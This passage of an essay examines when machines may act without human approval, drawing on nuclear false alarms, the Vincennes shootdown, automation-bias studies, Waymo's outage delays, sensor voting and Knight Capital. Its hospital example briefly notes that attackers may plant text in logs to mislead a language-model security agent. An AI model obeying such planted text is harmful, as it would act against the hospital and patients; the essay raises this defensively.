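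The officers had plenty of practice at dismissing warnings. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 conferences in 1979 to assess possible threats to North America, as well as 1,544 routine ones. There was no attack, so an officer who called every warning false would have had a perfect record. We therefore can't tell from these alarms how reliably the officers would have recognised a real attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether they could have coped with an attack that began amid stray data, and Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

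Hart and Goldwater also concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war, because people controlled every step. But in 1985 GAO, the audit office of Congress, testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist cited by the National Security Archive, thought the officers might have reacted more strongly in a crisis, or if a Soviet missile test had happened at the same time.

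### Petrov's guess

In September 1983, Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov's job was to assess satellite warnings and report them to superiors, who would have had to decide what to do. He did not control any missiles, so The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) goes too far when it credits this single doubting officer with stopping a Soviet nuclear launch.

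Shortly after midnight on September 26, the system indicated one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov had about five minutes to decide, and he reported a false alarm. In later interviews he explained that an American first strike would surely involve far more than five missiles, that he did not trust the new satellite system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The last reason was weak, because missiles launched so recently would probably still have been below the radars' horizon. He also said the odds that the alarm was real had seemed about even.

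The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket engines. Petrov didn't know that, but he knew something about how countries start nuclear wars, knowledge that the trigger did not include. This knowledge was useful but could have misled him, because an enemy that wanted to kill the Soviet leadership before a larger attack might well have started with five missiles.

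### USS Vincennes

Five years later, expectations misled the crew of an American cruiser. On July 3, 1988, USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The captain had roughly four minutes to decide whether to fire. About seven minutes after takeoff, the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

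The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's recollections with the data recorded by Aegis, the ship's combat system. Aegis had recorded an aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members told the captain it was descending towards the ship. One operator had also reported a military code, which probably came from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas. The investigators thought stress and the expectation of an attack had made crew members unconsciously distort the data.

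The consoles made the mistake easier to make. They showed the altitude as a number, so an operator had to remember earlier readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

An automatic response might also have shot down Flight 655, because the airliner flew towards the ship and did not answer radio warnings, which could have been enough to set off a simple trigger. But in this case the people in the loop made the evidence worse, because the computer had the correct altitude and the crew reported a wrong one to the captain.

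### Experiments on automation bias

The Vincennes crew contradicted correct information from a machine. Experiments on automation bias mostly test for the opposite mistake, in which people accept incorrect information from one.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that prompted them to respond to events, and others had only the gauges. When the aid missed an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it and they knew the gauges were reliable.

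Professionals make these mistakes too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
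| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This is compatible with the Swedish screening trial, in which radiologists using AI found more cancers. An AI system that is usually right can improve the average result even if people rarely catch its errors. A hospital or an army therefore can't infer from a good average how well its people would stop the system when it fails.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024) ran a much larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after receiving a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system. The researchers varied how competent the adviser was said to be. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias was strongest among people who knew a little about AI, and levelled off among those who knew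 the most. This suggests a short introductory course could make an operator too trusting. However, the participants were members of the public who faced no danger, so the results may not apply to trained crews.

In a newer trial, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Each diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Doctors who received correct advice scored 84.9% on average, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%. They had 75 minutes, or more than 12 minutes per case, so extra time alone does not remove the bias. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites other research in which shorter deadlines made the bias worse.

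### When silence counts as consent

If the operator fails to respond, a machine that needs approval does not act, but a machine subject only to a veto does. To use a veto, the operator has to notice that the machine is about to act, understand why that would be wrong, and cancel the action before the veto window closes.

Suppose a supervisor notices 90% of alarms, understands 80% of those in time, and presses the right button in time for 95% of the alarms understood. Suppose also that the supervisor's judgment is always correct when there is time for it. The supervisor completes all three steps for about 68 of every 100 alarms.

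| | Veto: the machine acts unless someone cancels | Approval: the machine waits for a yes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 false alarms | 32 wrong responses | No wrong responses |
| 100 real events | No missed events | 32 missed events |

The same person, with the same skill and lapses, protects fully against one kind of error and partly against the other. Under the earlier rule for waiting, a veto suits the gas valve, while approval usually suits a weapon aimed at something that may be an airliner.

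A veto also leaves a poorer record than an approval. If nobody cancels, the log can't show whether the supervisor agreed, was still reading the screen, or had left the room. An approval at least shows that someone pressed a button, though not that the person thought about it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 approved a label that the computer had already supplied.

### A legal minimum of five seconds

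In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the requirement when a mission required it, as long as they notified Congress. The rule would exempt defensive systems that must respond without delay.

The proposal bases the number largely on research about drivers. It states that people cannot build even minimal awareness of a situation in less than about three seconds, and gain little after about seven. In the study it cites, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to reproduce the cars' positions and relative speeds. Accuracy on positions stopped improving at 7 to 12 seconds, but accuracy on speeds was still improving at 20. An air-defence crew has to judge how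 a target is moving as well as where it is, so five seconds looks short even on this evidence.

The proposal also states that automatic and manual modes no longer differ meaningfully when an operator has ten seconds or less, because nobody can understand and override a recommendation that quickly. By that standard, its five-second window would be too short. Americans for Responsible Innovation acknowledges that five seconds is a bare minimum and that operators also need training, displays that show the reasons for a recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question it.

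Five seconds can be enough to answer one prepared question if the answer is already on the screen. In June 1980, the boards that showed the false missile counts also showed sensor indications, so an officer could have noticed quickly that the sensors had detected no missiles. An arrow beside the aircraft's altitude on the Vincennes's displays might have let the crew see at a glance that it was climbing. Five seconds is too short to phone another command post, radio an aircraft, or find out why two sources disagree.

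The time for a human check also shrinks when several targets appear together. If 20 targets arrive at once and each has its own five-second delay, one operator has a quarter of a second for each.

What happens if the operator does nothing also matters. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes the rule as keeping a human in the loop, which implies that the weapon would wait for approval. But a law that required only a five-second delay would also permit a weapon that fires when the countdown ends. Congress would need to require approval separately.

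The exemption covers many of the hardest cases. It might well cover Patriot, a defensive system whose shootdowns the proposal uses as evidence, and the planned orbital interceptors, which may leave an officer only seconds to decide. The rule would therefore apply mainly to attacks, such as a drone choosing a vehicle to strike. Attacks often leave time for a much longer check, but five seconds could become the normal allowance instead of the minimum.

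The waiver may be the more useful part. Commanders would have to justify each autonomous attack as an exception, and Congress would learn how often they used the waiver. Whether this restrained them would depend on how readily they granted themselves waivers.

### When too many cars ask for help

Waiting for approval can do damage too. On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also request confirmation from a person before going. The company introduced these requests as a precaution when it first deployed the cars.

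The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that the cars' requests to staff rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., around five hours after the first signals failed. Staff took longer to reply, and some cars waited at intersections for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo points out that heavy traffic and other drivers caused some of the stops, so not all of them were waits for confirmation.

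The delays affected other people. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. People had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. City staff called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one of them waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

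Waits grow long when requests arrive even slightly faster than staff can answer them. Suppose 20 people answer requests from driverless cars and each request takes 30 seconds, so they handle 40 a minute. If 38 requests arrive each minute, a car normally gets a fairly quick answer. If 45 arrive, the queue grows by five cars a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and a new request takes almost four minutes to reach the front. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of staff to cars.

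Waiting cars can also block one another. Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of law and technology, notes that staff may have to release particular cars first to clear them, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

The requests had a common cause. Waymo could plan for the number of cars that normally need help, but a power cut made many of them send the same request at the same time. One person could have answered more efficiently for the whole area. As Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, the company can now tell all its cars about a regional outage, so they no longer need to request help at each dark signal.

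Neither of Waymo's accounts gives a figure for how often a remote assistant told a car not to proceed. If this almost never happened, the check mostly added delay, but if it was common, removing the check could cause crashes. The 7,000 crossings don't show which is true, because some of the cars may have crossed only after a person confirmed it was safe.

### Information or a signature

A human check adds information only if the person rejects false alarms at a higher rate than real ones. Someone who approves every alarm adds no information, and neither does someone who rejects 30% of alarms at random, although the second person's record would look more careful.

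Suppose half the alarms at the hypothetical air-defence battery described earlier are real. If the operator recognises 95% of airliners and mistakes 2% of missiles for airliners, an approval raises the chance that the target is a missile from 50% to about 95%, which is high enough to justify firing. If the operator instead catches only 35% of the computer's mistakes, like the students who followed 65% of the wrong recommendations, an approval raises the chance to only about 60%. Firing on that approval would kill far more people on average than it saved.

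The operator is more likely to catch a mistake by checking evidence that the computer did not use, as when officers in 1980 looked at the sensors or Petrov considered how a real attack would begin. Extra time helps only if the person uses it to find such evidence. In the case of the Chinese ship, nobody did this until shortly before the boarding.

The person must also be free to refuse. A bomber commander who could start engines and stop them again was able to respond to a warning without assuming it was true. Refusing is much harder for an operator who must either fire or risk the deaths of everyone nearby. Training people to react quickly and trust the system, as the Army did with its Patriot crews, makes refusal harder still.

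An organisation can measure how much a human check adds by mixing staged alarms into ordinary work, with the weapon or machine disconnected. The staged alarms should include both false alarms and realistic attacks, because an operator who dismisses everything would pass a test with only false alarms. Operators should also face the same deadline, number of alarms and other duties as in a real emergency. The Vincennes crew had to judge the airliner while fighting gunboats, and Waymo's confirmation system worked until hundreds of cars needed it on the same evening.

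## What should be true before a machine may act alone?

Staged alarms may show that a human check adds little, but they don't show that the machine would do better alone. The failures described so far suggest six conditions that an owner should meet before letting it act alone. Each has to be a test that the machine can fail, because someone eager to switch it on will always think that conditions like "reliable sensors" and "thorough testing" have been met.

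| Condition | It fails if | Who checks, and when | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human confirmation would come too late | Trained staff answer in time in surprise drills | Someone outside the project, before approval and every year | The machine asks for approval |
| Independent kinds of evidence agree | Only one kind supports the alarm | Engineers look for shared parts beforehand; the machine compares the evidence each time | Safe default, and a person gets an alert |
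| Inputs are fresh, plausible and inside the operating envelope | A reading is old or impossible, or conditions differ from those in the trials | The machine, each time | The machine ignores the input; if too few remain, safe default |
| Trials have measured the false-alarm rate | The rate could exceed the agreed limit, or nobody tried to fool the machine | Independent testers, before approval and after every change | The machine records what it would have done but does not act |
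| The action is the mildest that works | A milder action does as well in trials | Engineers and the people a mistake would hurt, before approval | The owner substitutes the milder action |
| A named person has accepted responsibility for the rule | Nobody has signed, or the signature has expired | An auditor regularly; the machine checks the expiry date | The machine asks for approval |

People have to judge before an emergency whether a machine's trials were realistic, and they should not be the people who built it. The machine can't make that judgment during the emergency, although it can check the age of its inputs in milliseconds.

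### Before the machine goes into service

To find out whether confirmation would come too late, the owner has to measure how fast the event develops and how fast people respond. The average response time can mislead, because if operators average 40 seconds but one in ten takes more than two minutes, a 90-second window will sometimes be too short. A clearer display or a second operator might solve the problem more cheaply than automation. If people respond in time by day but not at night, the machine needs authority to act alone only at night.

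The owner needs to set a limit on the false-alarm rate before the trials start, or they will be tempted to accept whatever rate the trials produce. In *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, Ye (2020) notes that IEC 61511, an international standard for industrial safety systems, requires engineers to specify how often a system may act unnecessarily. Ye writes that many people are unfamiliar with this figure because they focus on the chance that the system will fail to act.

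In a realistic trial, the machine receives live inputs but can't act, and people later investigate every alarm. Such trials have to be long, because a machine that gives no false alarms in 90 days could still have a true rate as high as one a month. In a hostile trial, independent testers try to cause both false alarms and misses. The owner should report the results of the two kinds of trial separately, because a low false-alarm rate in ordinary conditions doesn't show how the machine would perform against an enemy.

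Big programmes can neglect to develop and test the rule that connects sensors to weapons. Gopalaswamy and Dant report that the contracts awarded so far for Golden Dome pay for hardware and launches, and that they found none for developing or testing such a rule.

A trained model also needs new trials whenever its developer updates it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for independent, periodic reviews of nuclear systems. It warns that AI may undermine earlier reviews' assumptions that systems behave largely as designed and that people can test them adequately.

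Engineers can find the mildest action that works by listing the possible actions in order of harm and testing them from the mildest up. They also have to check what each action does when there is no emergency. American reactor rules in the eCFR, for example, require that firefighting equipment not significantly impair the reactor's safety systems if it bursts or goes off by mistake.

The person who accepts responsibility should read the trial results, be able to switch the machine off, and be accountable for both the harm it does and the harm it prevents. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guide to controlling software agents, describes a similar arrangement called a persistent trust grant, in which a reviewer approves a type of action once and the agent can then repeat it without asking. AWS advises never approving all future actions of a type. It recommends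 that each grant be revocable and limited to a specific command or resource, and that riskier actions be ineligible or regularly reconfirmed.

### How sensors vote

Voting logic sets how many sensors must agree before a machine acts. Suppose the sensors' errors are independent, and each sensor has a 1% chance of a false alarm when nothing is happening and a 1% chance of missing a real event.

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of a miss |
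|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| One of two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Three of three | 0.0001% | 2.97% |

This example assumes that each sensor independently has a 1% chance of missing an event and a 1% chance of raising a false alarm. With one-of-two voting, either sensor can start the response, so the machine misses an event only if both sensors do, a chance of 0.01% (1% × 1%). But either sensor can also raise a false alarm, so the chance of one almost doubles. With two-of-two voting, both sensors must agree, so the chance of a false alarm falls to 0.01% and the chance of a miss almost doubles. With two-of-three voting, a false alarm requires two sensors to be wrong together. There are three possible pairs, so the chance is about 0.03%, and the chance of a miss is the same.

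Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018), a paper by an engineering consultancy, shows the same pattern for equipment breakdowns in industrial plants. In its example, a single device fails to act 3.3% of the time when it is needed. One-of-two voting cuts this to 0.14% but doubles the rate of needless shutdowns. Two-of-two voting makes needless shutdowns about 1,500 times rarer but raises the chance of failing to act to 6.6%. Two-of-three voting has a 0.43% chance of failing to act and causes about 500 times fewer needless shutdowns than a single device, but it is the most expensive and complicated of the four arrangements.

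Some reactors detect low water with four sensors in two pairs, an arrangement that the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* describes as "one out of two taken twice." The reactor shuts down when at least one sensor in each pair detects low water. With the 1% error rates above, this would give a 0.04% chance of a false alarm and a 0.02% chance of a miss. One broken sensor can't shut the reactor down, and staff can test the sensors while the reactor is running.

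The owner also has to decide how the machine should count a broken sensor. If one of three sensors fails and counts as a "no", both of the others must detect the event before the machine acts, and the chance of a miss rises to about 2%. If it counts as a "yes", either of the others can start the response, and the chance of a false alarm rises to about 2%. For a gas valve, "yes" is probably the better choice. For a missile battery, the machine should count it as a "no" and alert the crew that the battery is now more likely to miss an attack.

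All the figures in the table hold only if errors are independent, and a shared cause can make joint false alarms far more likely. Reactor designers try to prevent such errors by separating sensors and using different types. A manual from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, describes two to four instruments for each protective function, physically separate and electrically isolated from one another. The reactor rules also call for different operating principles where practical. Under these rules, several failures with one cause count as a single failure, which must not disable the protection.

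Nobody has fully solved the problem of redundant equipment failing simultaneously. The original version of the Atomic Energy Commission's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* listed it among the matters yet to be settled, and the current version still does. Some plants add a backup that works differently from the main protection system, but the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, reports that countries have not agreed on how different it should be. The NRC also warns that a shared software defect can start a safety action when nothing is wrong.

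### Two kinds of sensor in nuclear warning

American missile warning uses two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, which the military calls dual phenomenology. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's engines, and ground radars detect radio waves that bounce off the missile. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, describes a 2011 US Strategic Command instruction that newer rules may have replaced.

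Infrared satellites and radars have different causes of false alarms. Sunlight reflected off clouds probably caused one in Soviet infrared satellites in 1983, and a falling rocket body caused one in an American radar in 1979. The sunlight would not have looked like a missile to a radar, and the cold rocket body would not have looked like a launch to an infrared satellite. Two infrared satellites watching from different angles can locate a missile more precisely than one can, but the same reflection might mislead both.

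Evidence from the second sensor takes time to arrive, because a radar can't detect a missile until the missile rises above the horizon. The second sensor may also have gaps in coverage. The 2011 instruction rated a type of sensor "green", the best rating, if it covered at least 75% of the area from which a threat might come. An attack through the uncovered area might produce only one kind of evidence.

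War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* gives another pair, infrared sensors and detectors of nuclear explosions. A nuclear flash at the end of a missile's track shows that the missile was nuclear, but only after it has exploded. Infrared and radar together can't show this beforehand, because a missile with an ordinary warhead can follow the same path.

Using two kinds of sensor helps only if their reports stay separate until someone or something compares them. Officers could reject the false alarms in the United States in 1979 and 1980 because they could see that the sensors themselves had detected nothing.

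Combining all the data into a single verdict can remove this check. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) found that Chinese military researchers are interested in using machine learning to combine data this way. Doing so can smooth out noise and keep the system working when one sensor fails, but an officer who sees only "missile, 97%" may not know whether the radar detected anything. Richter and Tom infer from published research that China probably lacks a strong two-sensor requirement, though they can't be sure how the actual system works. One solution would be to show a separate verdict for each kind of sensor beside the combined one.

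The practice also works better against ballistic missiles than against cruise missiles and bombers. Richter and Tom point out that these weapons give off much less heat than ballistic missiles, so satellites may not be able to provide the second kind of evidence.

### Choosing a safe default

When sensors disagree or stop reporting, the machine still has to do something, even if that is carrying on as before. If a car is travelling at 70 miles an hour and its cameras and radar disagree about the road ahead, driving on for three seconds means covering about 94 metres without knowing what is there. Braking hard might cause the car behind to hit it.

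A designer can choose a default in four steps:

1. List the situations the system might be in when its inputs fail.
2. For each possible action, work out the harm if the event is real and the harm if it isn't.
3. Choose the action whose worse outcome is easiest to accept, preferring one that people can undo.
4. Work out how long that action stays safe and who has to take over before then.

| Situation | Default | What has to follow |
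|---|---|---|
| The boiler room's gas sensor fails | Close the valve | Someone restores the heating before the pipes freeze |
| A reactor loses power | Drop the control rods | Pumps or another system keep cooling the fuel |
| A car's sensors disagree on a motorway | Slow gradually and leave the traffic lane if the way is clear | Someone takes over or collects the car |
| A car has hit something it can't identify | Stay still | A person checks underneath |
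| An air-defence battery can't tell a missile from an airliner | Hold fire and warn people to take cover | The crew seeks evidence from outside the battery |

The default for a car in moving traffic differs from the default for a car that may have someone under it, because the dangers are different. In 2023, a Cruise driverless car applied the moving-traffic default and dragged a pedestrian.

Keeping a machine in its safe default state may take continuing work, as it does in a nuclear reactor. American rules require a reactor's protection system to fail into a safe or otherwise acceptable state if it loses power, is disconnected or is exposed to conditions such as fire. Because the fuel still needs cooling after the reactor shuts down, a separate rule requires a cooling system that works if the plant loses either its own power or power from the grid, even with one further failure. The rules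 also require certain automatic valves to move to the safer position when they lose power. The designer has to determine that position for each pipe, since a valve that holds back radioactive material may be safer closed, while one that supplies cooling water may be safer open.

The battery has no fully safe default, since warning people to take cover reduces the harm from a missile that gets through but does not eliminate it. Its owner should put more effort into getting better evidence, because no default will make up for poor evidence.

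### Who may declare that the threat has grown?

Many systems have a cautious mode for normal times and a faster one for emergencies. The switch to the faster mode needs as much care as the trigger for an automatic action, because it can remove a safeguard from every later decision.

Under the American missile-warning instruction, operators at stations that warn forces in a region had to take two separate actions to release a missile report in peacetime, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis or war, the site commander could reduce this to one. Allowing a single action was reasonable for warnings, because it saved time and operators had to cancel a false report immediately. It would be a poor model for weapons, because nobody can cancel a shot that has already hit.

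Golden Dome's planned shift towards automation during an attack needs similar scrutiny. Gopalaswamy and Dant ask who may order the shift, which targets the system may then engage alone, and what happens if an adversary learns what triggers the shift.

Suppose an air-defence system switches to automatic fire when it detects more than 20 incoming objects within five minutes. An enemy can remove the human check by launching 25 cheap drones or creating 25 false radar echoes. The system may then waste its interceptors or shoot down a friendly aircraft. The enemy could also send 19 missiles and keep the defenders in the slower mode, where a human confirms each shot. A secret threshold would help for a while, but the enemy can discover it by sending drones and watching the response.

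A change to a more automatic mode should therefore meet its own conditions:

- A named commander or deputy declares it. Neither the machine nor the crew operating it can do so alone.
- The evidence comes from somewhere other than the tracks that the machine would fire at. Otherwise, one deception can both remove the human check and supply the false target.
- The machine has passed its trials in the new mode, with the number of targets and the jamming that people expect in an emergency.
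- Everyone who can give the machine an order knows which mode it is in. According to Hawley, a director whose order to prepare Patriot launchers led to the loss of an American jet in 2003 did not have this in mind.
- The authority ends at a set time unless the commander renews it.

The machine can have more freedom to leave automatic mode than to enter it. If a sensor fails, the machine might return to human approval without asking anyone. But an enemy who knows this could jam the sensor just before an attack, so the crew has to practise defending the base in the slower mode too.

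Sometimes nobody with authority will be reachable. The simplest rule is for the machine to stay in its current mode, and having more deputies makes it less likely that this rule will be needed. If the owner lets the machine change mode when communications fail, the enemy has a reason to attack the communications.

### A hospital computer at three in the morning

A hypothetical hospital has 6,000 computers and an AI security agent that reads their logs. If ransomware (a program that encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment) starts spreading from one of the computers, the hospital wants the agent to cut that computer off the network. If the agent is wrong, a nurse may lose access to a patient's drug record, or a monitor may stop sending alarms to the nurses' station.

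**Time.** In drills, a harmless imitation of the ransomware reached a second computer after 90 seconds. Day staff almost always responded within 45 seconds, but the analyst on call at night took about six minutes. The agent therefore fails the first condition by day, when staff can usually respond before the ransomware spreads, and it must ask for their approval. It can act alone only at night.

**Evidence.** The agent acts alone only if software on the computer reports that something is rapidly rewriting files and the network equipment reports that the computer is trying to connect to many others. Ransomware that controls the computer could tamper with the file report, but not easily with the network report. A large software update could trigger both reports, so the agent also checks the update schedule.

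The language model's assessment does not count as a third vote, because it is based on the same logs. An attacker may also have written text into those logs to mislead the model. AWS advises using fixed rules to classify an action's risk and treating a language model's output only as an optional input that the rules recheck. The hospital's model can explain the alarm to the analyst, but a short program makes the final check before the agent disconnects anything.

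**Inputs.** Both reports must be less than ten seconds old, and the computer must be of a type included in the trials. If the computer is missing from the hospital's inventory, the agent calls the analyst, because an unknown device could be either an intruder's laptop or a new ventilator.

**Trials.** The hospital set a limit of one false cut a week. It then ran the agent for 90 nights without letting it act, and the agent would have made five false cuts. Allowing for chance, the true rate might be twice as high, which is still within the limit. The hospital had no real attacks during the trial, so testers measured misses by releasing the imitation ransomware on spare computers. They also tricked the agent into choosing healthy computers by sending traffic under those computers' addresses. The hospital changed the rule to identify each computer by its physical network socket and repeated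 the trials.

Cutting a computer off completely is acceptable in an office but could be dangerous on a ward, so the hospital chose different actions for different computers.

| Computer | Both signals | One signal |
|---|---|---|
| Office computer | Cut it off | Block its connections to other workstations |
| Ward computer | Block everything except reading patient records | Call the analyst |
| Computer controlling equipment attached to a patient | Call the analyst and the ward | Call the analyst and the ward |

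The medical director signs the rule because the director is responsible for harm to patients from both ransomware and a mistaken disconnection. The permission lasts six months and covers only the listed actions and computers. If it expires, the agent must again ask for confirmation before acting.

At 3:12 one Sunday morning, a computer in the accounts office starts rewriting hundreds of files. Eight seconds later, the network equipment detects the computer trying to reach 130 others. The program confirms that both signals are recent, no update is due, the computer is on the office list, and the permission is still valid. Two seconds later, well before the ransomware can spread, the agent cuts the computer off and calls the analyst. The log records the evidence, the rule, the director's name and the time the analyst responded. If the same signals had come from a computer controlling an infusion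 pump, the agent would have left it connected and called the analyst and the ward, and a nurse could have gone to the patient while the analyst investigated.

The default also matters when the agent asks for approval and nobody answers. AWS suggests that a system should then usually block the proposed operation, which in this case would leave the infected computer connected. Leaving it connected is still the right default for the infusion pump, but for an office computer, restricting connections until somebody responds would be safer.

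During a wave of attacks on other hospitals, the director on call might let the agent act alone by day as well. The director would first need either an outside warning, checked by telephone, or an infection that a person had confirmed. A burst of alarms from the agent would not be enough, because an attacker could trigger one to make the agent cut off more computers.

### When strict conditions cause misses

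The tests may stop a machine from responding to a real attack. If it makes five checks during an event and each wrongly blocks 5% of real events, the machine will act on only about 77% of real events, assuming the errors are independent. The implanted defibrillators that failed to treat some patients in time had this kind of problem.

Suppose each of the hospital's two signals detects 95% of attacks. If the agent needs both signals before it fully cuts off a computer, it will do so in only about 90% of attacks. In the rest, if the night analyst takes six minutes to respond and the number of infected computers doubles every 90 seconds, the attack will reach 16 computers. Acting on either signal would miss only about 0.25% of attacks, but it would also cut off computers whenever a backup rewrote many files or a technician scanned the network.

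The rules in the table above reduce this problem by letting one signal start a milder action on office computers. Military warning follows a similar principle. The instruction that Hayes analysed required warnings of an attack on the United States to be unambiguous, but it accepted more false reports of short-range missiles because the troops being warned had so little time to react.

Some of the conditions also add no delay during the event, since the agent doesn't have to repeat its trials or find the medical director at 3:12 a.m. These conditions can still delay the agent's introduction, and a hospital attacked during the 90-night trial will be worse off for having waited.

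The objection is strongest when an enemy can make a condition fail. If a battery always needs two kinds of sensor to fire automatically, an enemy can stop it from doing so by destroying one kind. Its owner has to decide in advance whether the battery may then fire using only the other. Relying on one kind of sensor may be acceptable over an empty sea during a war, when the chance of hitting an airliner is tiny, but not beside a busy airport.

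People who want faster responses may remove checks without measuring what those checks prevented. Richter and Tom report that a Chinese missile official won praise for eliminating security measures that slowed command. The opposite mistake is to add a check after every false alarm and never remove any. To avoid both, the owner should record each time a condition blocks an action and find out whether the event was real. If the hospital's update schedule blocks ten cuts in a year and three of those computers were infected, the hospital should change that condition, because a scheduled update does not prove that the update is rewriting the files.

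## How can the damage from a wrong response be limited?

Even a machine that meets strict conditions will sometimes act wrongly, so its owner should assume that a future trigger will be false and work out how much harm the machine could do before something stops it. If the machine repeats an action, the total harm is roughly the harm per action, times the actions per minute, times the minutes until it stops. Better sensors make wrong responses rarer but don't reduce any of these three numbers.

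Suppose an unscheduled software update at the hypothetical hospital makes thousands of office computers look infected one night, and the security agent can cut off 200 a minute. If the analyst on call takes six minutes to respond, 1,200 computers will be offline by then. If the agent were limited to cutting off ten computers an hour, only ten would be offline. The table shows how the hospital could apply this limit and six others, and how each might fail.

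| Limit | At the hospital | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Start with a reversible step | Block a computer's connections to other workstations before cutting it off | The step does lasting harm if nobody reverses it in time |
| Cap the rate and number of actions | Ten cuts an hour, then call the analyst | A real attack infects more than ten computers |
| Set boundaries of place and target | Network equipment ignores the agent's commands about ward computers | Staff move a computer to a ward and nobody updates the list |
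| Make authority expire | Permission to act alone by day ends after 12 hours unless the director renews it | It runs out during an attack, or the director renews it out of habit |
| Release changes in stages | A new version of the agent controls 50 computers for a week before it controls the rest | The fault appears only in rare conditions |
| Provide an independent stop control | A switch on the network equipment blocks all the agent's commands | Nobody knows when to use it |
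| Keep a full record | A separate computer stores the inputs, the version of the rule and each action | The record shows what the agent did but not the readings behind it |

An automatic action may be reversible only for a limited time. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon's freezer mystery holds a warning about military AI* reports that in August 2026, all the freezers at the shop on Fort Huachuca, an army base in Arizona, went into defrost mode overnight and the frozen stock spoiled. Ten minutes of defrosting would have done no harm. A timer that ended each defrost, or a rule that only one freezer could defrost at a time, would have saved most of the food, whatever the cause was.

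A cap limits what an automatic system can do regardless of its sensor readings. Examples are AWS's limit on how much capacity a failover can remove and the limits Boeing put on the redesigned MCAS. But an attacker who knows about a cap can use it up. If the cap is ten computers and a burst of fake traffic makes the system cut off ten healthy ones, it can't cut off the infected one. When the system reaches its cap, it should call a person and switch to a milder action instead of stopping.

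Boundaries and caps are also much stronger if something other than the machine enforces them. If the agent's own program contains the list of ward computers, a fault in that program can affect both the action and the limit. *Losing the Loop*, from INSS at the US National Defense University, includes defined mission sets and enforced review cycles among its bounds on military autonomy. A mission set would be weak protection if the drone's own software determined which mission applied.

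### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. On August 1, 2012, its order-routing program made millions of trades that nobody wanted, and the company lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the causes in SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings:

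1. The program split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It was supposed to stop when it had traded enough shares.
2. Knight had stopped using an old function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 it moved the code that counted completed trades and did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer tell when an order was complete.
3. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
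4. On August 1, the eighth server ran Power Peg. In response to 212 customer orders, it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes.

That is almost 1,500 trades a second, and an average loss of about $170,000 a second.

Knight's staff had warnings, and almost an hour and a half to find the fault, before it cost the firm any money. From 8:01 a.m. until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent them 97 emails that referred to the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

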